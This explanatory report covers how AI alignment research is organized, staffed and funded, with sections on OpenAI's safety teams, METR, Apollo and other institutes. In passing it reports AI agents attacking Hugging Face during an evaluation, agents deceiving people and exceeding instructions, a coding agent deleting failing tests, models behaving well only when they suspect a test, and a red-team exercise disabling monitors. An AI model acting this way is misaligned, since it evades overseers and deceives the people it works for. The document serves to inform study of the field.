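# How alignment research is organized and managed

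## What an organizational form is, and who does alignment research

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of safety research, which also covers misuse of AI and testing models for dangerous abilities. Alignment researchers work in AI companies, nonprofit institutes, universities and government bodies, and some work alone. Where they work largely determines which models they can examine and whether anyone outside their organization learns what they found.

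### The work and what it consumes

Most alignment research is experimental. A team trains or prompts a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) and measures what changes. To study deception, for instance, researchers can train a model to lie about one subject and then check whether ordinary safety training stops the lying. Evaluators leave the model as it is and give it tasks that would bring out a worrying behaviour if the model were prone to it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer and try to work out what they represent. A smaller group tries to prove mathematical results about idealized agents or about what a training method can guarantee.

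In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, meaning scores that software computes. Silva criticizes the field for this because much of the evidence of harm to people comes from audits and studies with participants. The reliance on automated metrics also means that nearly all published safety work needs a model and computers to run it on.

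Organizations complain more about a lack of skilled people than about any other shortage. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a study of whether IT consultancies could supply staff for safety work, starts from the premise that access to technical talent is the bottleneck. It also assumes that few organizations outside the frontier companies and some academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work at production speed. The shortage looks uneven. By one estimate from spring 2026, research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people this year, several times the number of full-time jobs in most counts of the field. Employers say they lack senior researchers, who can work without supervision and train junior ones.

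Computing power is easier to buy, though its cost rises steeply with the size of the model. Access to models is harder to get, because money alone may not secure it. Anyone can send messages to a commercial model and read the replies, which is enough for a good deal of evaluation. Interpretability research requires the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Some developers publish their weights, but usually only people inside the company that trained a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) have full access to it.

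Different kinds of work also need different timelines. A theorist may go years without a result, while an evaluation meant to inform a product launch has to finish before the launch.

### Four questions

An organizational form is a standing arrangement that determines who pays, who chooses the research question, who controls the results, and how long the commitment lasts. Access to models and computing power mostly follows from these, so it is not listed separately. Legal status determines less than one might expect. For example, a nonprofit that depends on one company's contracts is close to being a department of that company, at least in terms of who pays.

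Suppose five researchers want to know whether a model's internals reveal when it is lying. They plan to train a few small models to deceive, use what they find inside those models to build a detector, and test it on a frontier model. The project would take about two years.

As a team in an AI company, they are paid from revenue and investors' money. They can propose the question, but managers rank it against everything else the safety staff could be doing, and a launch may pull all five onto testing for a month. The company decides what gets published. It has good reason to publish a detector that works, but less reason to publish one that fails on its own product. In return, the five can run the detector on an unreleased model, and if it works, they can ask colleagues to use it in training. The commitment has no end date, but it may not last long. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team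 within a year of announcing it.

Now suppose the same five people set up a nonprofit on a two-year grant from a foundation. They choose their own research question, as long as it is one the foundation will want to keep funding. They can publish freely unless they have agreed to restrictions in exchange for access to a company's model, and the third step of their plan gives them a strong reason to agree. Without that access, they could finish the detector on open models and never learn whether it works on the systems that worry them. At some point in the second year, one of the five will be writing grant applications instead of doing research.

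A doctoral group would be one professor and four students, with stipends from the university and research grants. Each student needs a thesis, so the professor divides the question into four pieces that examiners will recognize as separate contributions. A student could write a good thesis on training small models to deceive, but not on keeping the detector working on each new model, however useful that might be. The group publishes its work by default. The students can stay with the problem for the length of a doctorate, longer than the foundation promised, but then they leave and take their know-how with them. The group probably has the least computing power of the three and has to bargain for access much as the nonprofit does.

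Real contracts blur these answers, and some arrangements are designed to combine them. Still, the example shows why the choice of form is a research decision as well as an administrative one. Any of the three groups could build the detector, but the second and third are much more likely to publish a report that the detector fails on a particular company's newest model, provided they have access to the model.

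Among the other forms, a company safety team works inside a firm that builds AI models, and the firm answers all four questions. An independent institute is a research organization, usually a nonprofit, outside companies, universities and government. A safety start-up raises money from investors and hopes to sell what it develops. Some are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose that their directors must weigh. A state institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, does or commissions safety research for a government. A university group gathers students and staff around a professor.

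Two forms are designed to be temporary. A focused research organization is a nonprofit with a full-time team, set up for a fixed period to build one defined tool, dataset or method. An ARPA-style programme, named after the American defence research agency, gives one director a budget, a deadline, and the power to choose and steer outside teams and to end their contracts. Among the least structured forms, an independent researcher works without an employer, on grants or savings, and a volunteer collaboration brings together people who have other jobs or are studying.

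### How many people do it

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese counted the field organization by organization in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese found about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the full-time work of one person) in technical safety research at about 70 organizations, and roughly 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy.

The typical organization is tiny, with a median size of 5 FTEs. The rows of McAleese's corrected table add up to 629 FTEs at 69 organizations, three of which had by then closed or given up technical research. Thirty-nine have five people or fewer and together employ about a fifth of the total. A third of the total works at the six largest: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation nonprofit METR (31), Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each), and the interpretability start-up Goodfire (29).

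These numbers are rough estimates. McAleese read team pages and LinkedIn profiles, considered each organization's output, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the companies, he relied mostly on published agendas and papers, which leaves out people who do safety work part of the time or never publish. He originally listed Apart Research twice, at 10 and at 40, until a reader pointed it out.

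The table's coverage is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It lists organizations that present themselves as doing AI safety, so it omits professors who work on the same problems but don't call their work AI safety. It also includes too much. It counts MATS, a training programme, as 20 FTEs, and several of the firms it lists sell security products that have little to do with alignment. The table represents ARPA-style programmes worst. ARIA, the British research agency, has a stated budget of £59 million for its programme on provably safe AI, but the table counts it as one person because nearly everyone it pays works elsewhere.

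McAleese also fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, but this deserves less weight than the headcount. His model assumes that every organization has had its present size since its founding, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. One researcher who was around in 2015 estimated that the field had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. If the model's early figures are too high, true growth was faster than 21%. The Shallow Review, a yearly map of technical safety work, gives a similar rate of around 20% on its *Methodology* page for 2025, but without a derivation, so the agreement may not mean much.

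A newer count, published in March 2026, covers four companies rather than the whole field. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column in Mint, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times McAleese's number. Some of the gap is probably hiring, but much of it must come from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included security staff, people who work on users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low, but none provided its own. Anthropic objected that safety work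 runs through all its main teams, which may well be true and makes a headcount of a "safety team" hard to interpret.

Publication counts suggest that many more people do some safety research than McAleese's table includes. Silva found 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The number of papers grew 38-fold over those five years, while the staff would have grown about 2.6-fold at McAleese's growth rate. The 2025 figure is also equal to two accepted conference papers for every FTE in his table, and many of those people do not write conference papers. Conference counts also miss some research, because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and researchers often release their newest work as preprints and blog posts.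 To assemble a collection of 1,780 papers, they had to add work from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The most likely explanation for the mismatch between papers and staff is that many safety papers come from ordinary machine-learning academics and company researchers, whom no list of safety organizations would include.

Replacing McAleese's figures for the same companies with Glass.ai's 373 would bring the technical total to just under 900. A fair guess for 2026 is therefore that around 1,000 people work full-time on technical safety research and several times as many contribute occasionally. The full-time figure for alignment alone would be noticeably lower.

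### Who pays, and how fast organizations come and go

A headcount covers only one point in time. The most detailed record of change over time is a table of 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, which one compiler published in 2026. Each row records one event, such as a founding, a grant, a publication or a change of direction, with its source and a rating of the compiler's confidence.

Its grants, which bear on the first of the four questions, total $764 million. Philanthropic funders gave about $415 million and governments about $339 million, most of the government money since 2023. The two sums are not fully comparable, because several of the government entries are multi-year budgets that ministers have announced but not yet paid out. Investors put a further $268 million into safety start-ups, mainly ones that sell security. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety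 teams, which they do not publish, so it may be missing the largest funder.

The table lists 24 new organizations in 2024, more than in any other year, and 7 in 2025. It also lists 8 closures or pivots (announced changes of an organization's main work) between 2024 and mid-2026. These data do not show that a boom in foundings ended abruptly or that nearly all organizations survived.

The compiler warns that recent years were covered in far more detail, from live sources, while the period from 2005 to 2015 rests on retrospectives. The 2024 record is therefore partly a product of more thorough collection. The Shallow Review had the same problem when its list of links grew from about 300 to about 800 in a year, which its editors attributed to both growth in the field and a more thorough search.

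The drop to 7 may also reflect an incomplete count. The compiler took the new organizations from an analysis of the field's growth, evidently McAleese's, which dates from September 2025. McAleese had already told a reader who saw his curve flattening that the year was not over. A start-up with two employees and no website is also easy to miss in its first months. Since the event table evidently draws on McAleese's list, it can't independently confirm it.

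The count of closures is probably too low. Only 3 of the 14 closures and pivots since 2005 are closures, and one of those was a company team and another a funder. McAleese lists an alignment group at New York University that ended in 2024, but it is not among the three. Small groups tend to announce their founding, but when the grant runs out, the members find other jobs and the website stays up. So the ratio of 31 to 8 is weak evidence of a new organization's chances of lasting.

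## Safety teams inside AI companies

A company safety team consists of employees whose main job is to make the company's AI models safer or to find out how dangerous they are. Companies organize these employees in several ways, and OpenAI has changed its arrangement repeatedly since 2023.

### Where the safety staff sit

In a separate safety division, the head of safety reports to the chief executive and ranks equally with the heads of research and product. The division sets its own priorities and bargains with the rest of the company for computing power. If a new model does badly on the division's tests, the head of safety can ask the chief executive to hold the release. But the division works at a distance from the people who train the models, so it may not see a problem until it has become hard to fix.

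A company can instead embed its safety staff in research and product teams, one or two to a team. Each works for a manager who sets their priorities and whose own targets are research results or launches. Their computing power comes out of the team's budget. An embedded researcher sees the design while it can still change, but has no right to delay anything and can only try to persuade the manager or complain to someone more senior.

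Other companies keep the safety staff together but have their leader report to the head of research. That executive divides computing power between training the next model and checking the current one, and hears objections to a release before the chief executive does. A sympathetic head of research can give safety staff influence over training itself, but if the head of research and the safety leader disagree, the objection goes first to the person whose schedule it would delay.

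None of these arrangements gives safety researchers the final say on a release. At OpenAI, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that in September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, widened its powers and removed Altman, the chief executive, from it. OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied. Below board level, the arrangement mostly determines how many managers an objection has to get past and what each would lose by agreeing with it.

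### OpenAI from Superalignment to Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then give it enough computing power to do the work at scale. The team would use other AI systems to help train and assess this automated researcher, and would search its behaviour and internals for problems. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether the whole procedure detected them.

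The company also promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. It did not specify how much it would provide each year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and so promised 20. It could provide 5 a year, or 1 or 2 a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports a similar example from a source, who said the team never learned which interpretation applied. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute.

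The team got little computing power under any of these readings. Half a dozen people familiar with its work, all anonymous, told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The two accounts may share sources, so the second is weaker confirmation than it seems. A promise to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year would technically allow such a figure, but the team could not run its current experiments on computing power it had yet to receive.

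Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

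Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. According to Goldman (2024), OpenAI disbanded the team, reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, and folded the work into its broader research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered that the company would put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. That choice is defensible, and it would have made the team less important even without a quarrel. By August, nearly half of those working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

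OpenAI formed a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. A month later Miles Brundage, who had run a separate group on readiness for advanced AI, resigned. Part of his staff moved under the chief economist, and Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the rest would go. Mission Alignment lasted until February 2026. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, reported that the company reassigned the team's six or seven members and called this a "routine reorganisation". Achiam resigned in July. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, though it was much smaller and no report mentions that it had a reserved share of computing power.

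Between 2025 and 2026 OpenAI moved responsibility for safety towards its research side. In March 2025 it made Mark Chen, the chief research officer, responsible for advancing both "capability and safety" (*Leadership updates*, 2025). About a year later Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. In July 2026 Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, with the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. His responsibilities had included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Saachi Jain became interim head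 of safety systems and reports to Glaese.

Chen explained the merger in a memo obtained by Wired and quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. He wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner. He also told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, argues that because Glaese reports to Chen, an objection to his release schedule would have to go through him. Chen's arrangement should help with problems that engineers are willing to fix once they know about them, but it should help much less when the fix requires delaying a release.

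OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin had first repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the denial and noted that nobody disputes the division of responsibilities by subject.

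The remaining dispute is therefore whether several subject leaders under one head of safety still make up a team. OpenAI says Jain, who also runs the rest of safety, judges models that are moderately worrying on two subjects at once. The assessments did continue. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), OpenAI gave its model Astra the first "Critical" rating for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework in September, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections.

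Staff kept leaving OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among the summer's departures. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the evaluation nonprofit METR while it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI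 safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Outsiders can't tell which account of the firings is right, because the evidence is on private phones and in company files.

Later that month Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, announced his return after leaving in May. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he will work on safety questions with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked him to come back. Infobae found no formal title in the announcements, so it is unclear how his role fits with Jain's and Glaese's.

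OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months and its Mission Alignment team about seventeen, both less than the two years that the five researchers in the earlier example needed for their lie detector. A researcher who joins such a team for a long project can therefore expect at least one change of boss before it ends. Reassigned staff may still finish what they started. The instability is not limited to safety teams, since OpenAI was reshuffling its product leadership in July 2026 too.

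### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's research pages in 2025 listed several teams. Alignment studies how to train and check models, Interpretability studies their internals, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and the Frontier Red Team tests what they could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI and leads alignment research there. Anthropic objected to Glass.ai's headcount on the grounds that safety work runs through all its main teams, which would mean that this work is also embedded outside the specialist groups. Under the company's 2025 scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was also the chief science officer, so one person held senior roles in both research and safety there too.

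Google DeepMind separates long-term work from product work more visibly. In 2024 its staff described an AGI Safety and Alignment team and a Gemini Safety team, which trains the current Gemini models to behave safely. Both were in one organization under Anca Dragan. In April 2025 the company described two review bodies. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's principles. The chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, which gives objections at least one route outside the research hierarchy.

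These descriptions come from the companies themselves and omit how much computing power each team requested and received, information that Kahn's sources revealed about OpenAI. Fewer people have complained to reporters about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but this does not show that those companies treat their teams better.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted at the whole company. No nonprofit could redirect so many engineers in a month. Little of the work is alignment research, though. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, does not change how the model behaves. Glass.ai's definition of safety staff included security staff, so a new count could show Anthropic's safety workforce doubling even if the company had added no alignment researchers.

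### Ten researchers, together or apart

A company might have ten product teams, including ones for a chat assistant, a coding agent and a voice service, and enough money for ten safety researchers. It could put all the researchers in one team or place one in each product team.

Suppose a coding agent starts deleting the tests that its code fails. A safety researcher who sits with the team building the agent would probably hear about it the same week. A central safety team might not find out until a review before launch, after the engineers have built other features on top of the faulty behaviour.

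Suppose all ten products run on the same underlying model, and in one conversation out of a thousand the model shows signs that it is behaving well only because it suspects a test. Each researcher reads 300 conversations a month and needs to see three examples to recognize the pattern. A researcher working alone has about a 0.4% chance of finding three in a month, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is under 4%. If they pool their 3,000 conversations, the chance rises to 58%. The embedded researchers could get the same benefit from a shared database and a weekly meeting if their managers allowed them the time, but in practice people tend to skip such meetings before a launch.

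A central team can also assign five people to one hard problem for two years, which embedded researchers cannot do. It can monitor models that no product team uses yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so if all the safety researchers had been embedded in product teams, nobody would have been watching those agents.

Embedded safety researchers and separate safety teams face different pressures. An embedded researcher who wants to delay a launch has to object alone to colleagues who have worked towards it for months, one of whom may write the researcher's performance review. Ten people in one team can object together, but they are easy to cut because they appear as a single line in the computing budget, and the company can abolish the team with one announcement. Ten embedded posts are harder to abolish, but they can turn into ordinary product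 jobs one by one without an announcement.

A company with only ten safety staff could sensibly keep six or seven together in a central team and lend the rest to the products in which models act most freely. The central team would still write the performance reviews of those on loan. The best split depends on the products, but a company that embeds everyone loses its long projects and most of its chance of noticing rare patterns.

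### Is it worth working inside?

Researchers who join these teams usually accept the restrictions because the important experiments need frontier models, only insiders have full access to those models, and a company is more likely to use results from its own staff.

Some safety research requires frontier models. Nobody could have explained the Hugging Face attack by studying a small open model, because investigators needed the records of what OpenAI's agents had done and written. The need is weaker for developing methods, since the five researchers could build their lie detector on small models almost anywhere. Supporters of doing this work inside companies reply that some behaviours, such as recognizing that they are being tested, may appear only in very capable models, so a method that works on a weak model could fail on a strong one. That is a good reason to run the last experiment on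 a frontier model, but it does not show that the preceding two years of work had to happen in the company.

Being an employee does not guarantee access either. Superalignment was inside OpenAI and still did not have enough chips. Outsiders can now see more than they could in 2023. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", except to categories such as model architectures, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. But the company sets the terms of access for outsiders, as it does for employees. In the Hugging Face investigation, the Hindustan Times reports, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, Korbak worried that METR would see too little, and the company settled on a limited inquiry. Insiders still have better access, but the gap is shrinking.

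The claim that companies use their own safety teams' results is the strongest of the three when a result improves the product. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots more useful and better behaved, and companies adopted it widely. Companies less readily adopt proposals that require them to give something up. In August 2026, Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning from the people monitoring it. Balesni, who has since left OpenAI, discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, but the company has not announced one.

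An outside report can have more effect than any internal one could. The Wall Street Journal credits METR's account of the Hugging Face attack with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. An Anthropic researcher who was shaken by it resigned in public days later, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. METR needed access and help from inside OpenAI, including Korbak's, to write the report, but it could publish because it did not work for the company. Its freedom to publish still has limits. After a separate pilot in which METR staff helped assess OpenAI's safety systems, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

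Employees have much less freedom to criticize their company publicly, sometimes even after they leave. Kahn reported that until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized it publicly. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never enforced it and would change the paperwork. A safety team is therefore the wrong place for someone who mainly wants to warn the public, but one of the best places for someone who wants to change how the next model is trained.

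## Independent institutes, safety start-ups and state institutes

Most research organizations outside the AI companies are in much the same position as METR. They can criticize a company in ways its employees can't, but they depend on someone else for money, models or both.

### Whom each form answers to

A nonprofit institute has no owners. Its board appoints the director and must spend the money on the organization's stated purpose. Donors can't direct the board, but they can stop donating. A safety start-up belongs to its founders, staff and investors, and the investors expect their shares to rise in value. Even if the start-up is a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, at least under the law of Delaware, where many American start-ups register. A state institute belongs to the government. It doesn't have to raise donations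 or sell anything, but ministers set its budget and can change its task.

These three kinds of organization overlap more in their funding than in their ownership. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research, now a company, still takes some philanthropic money.

### METR, FAR.AI and LawZero

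METR assesses what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. METR had a budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a machine-written profile that may contain errors. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million of new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. That is nearly nine times the 2025 budget, though donors often spread commitments over several years.

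METR's largest project in the first half of 2026 was the Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. They tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. They also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions, and examined whether the companies' safeguards would stop an agent that attempted something harmful. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking.

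To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, and METR says they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had. Current models do their hardest reasoning in writing that a monitor can read, so METR judged that the same attack would be very hard for these models.

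FAR.AI, founded in 2022, has fewer researchers and a broader programme. It studies deception and how models fail under deliberate attack, and runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments made during 2025, which the institute planned to use to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance division and train at least 20 fellows annually. Its main funders include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund, so some of FAR.AI's money probably comes from the industry it studies. The institute also aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, which funders would find much harder to check than the hiring plan.

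The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in 2025 with about $30 million in donations. It is trying to build Scientist AI, Bengio's term for a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could judge whether another system's planned action is dangerous. A company that makes its money from AI agents has little reason to prioritize such a project.

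### Apollo, Goodfire and Safe Superintelligence

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people overseeing it. It began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles a project's money and legal affairs. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet companies' growing demand for its research and evaluations, and that AI safety would become a large market. Investors led by the firm 50Y are paying for a separate product team, which is starting with tools to monitor AI coding agents. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside firm it hired, so the investors did not get donor-funded work for free.

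One of the three seats on Apollo's board belongs to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six, a second will join. Mission directors hold a third of the votes at either size, so they can object to a decision but can't block an ordinary majority.

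Luthien, another safety group that is becoming a public benefit corporation, gives its founders more control. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if other shares carry one, the founders will keep a majority of the votes until they own less than an eighth of the company. Luthien's charter also allows for an outside board member to guard the mission, but the founders have put off appointing one and have set no deadline.

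Goodfire develops tools for looking inside models and changing how they behave. Anthropic was among the investors in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. Interpretability suits a start-up better than most alignment research does, because customers may pay to find out why their own models fail, while theoretical work such as proofs about idealized agents has less obvious customers.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised far more than either. Its funding totals $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Economist, as cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). That is about ten times the total of all the grants in the event table, which covers 2005 to 2026. The company promised on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its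 investors therefore earn a return only if it builds the kind of system whose dangers the other organizations study. It could just as easily be classified as a frontier AI company that has not yet released a model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, the largest employer in McAleese's table, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million from the government in 2023. Its staff test companies' models, sometimes before release, and publish Inspect, free software for running such tests. It also funds research elsewhere, including in universities.

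British law does not require companies to give the institute their models, so it needs their consent, as a nonprofit does. But it can offer them something in return, because the government has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no charity could obtain. The institute also has close links with the intelligence services. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in late 2025 that its new interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the AI chief at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

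### What "independent" can mean

An organization can be independent of AI companies in its funding, access to models, staff or publications, but few are independent in all four.

METR has the strictest funding rules. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. The rule on employee donations was once looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it would accept gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which saves it money and would be awkward to lose.

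METR is least independent when it comes to access. The Frontier Risk Report depended on the consent of four companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators post inspectors inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass the company, but it could not force Anthropic to restore access.

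Friendships and marriages are harder to regulate than donations. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In *Holden Karnofsky*, METR discloses that a former unpaid adviser is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Readers can use such disclosures to discount a report, but they can't tell by how much. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have worked or studied alongside the people who build them, so a rule as strict as the accountants' might leave METR with very few candidates.

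Even outside assessors of the same company differ in how freely they can publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of assessor at Anthropic. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, while those at the middle level don't. METR is the only assessor at the highest level. It has the most access, and Anthropic has given up the right to block its reports. The company can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

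In November 2026 METR released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called the study "heavily redacted". Readers can't check such redactions, so they have to trust METR's judgement of them, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

### A donor with Anthropic shares

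In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of interest in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the accusation without checking it. Bass notes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. He claims that the couple's philanthropy supports METR, that METR writes favourable reviews of Anthropic, and that these reviews raise the value of the stake.

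Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna largely fund, said the shares had not gone there. If so, Moskovitz would not profit personally from a rise in the share price, but the foundation would have more to give away. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market launch in November. A METR report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $120 million, more than METR raised from all its donors in six months.

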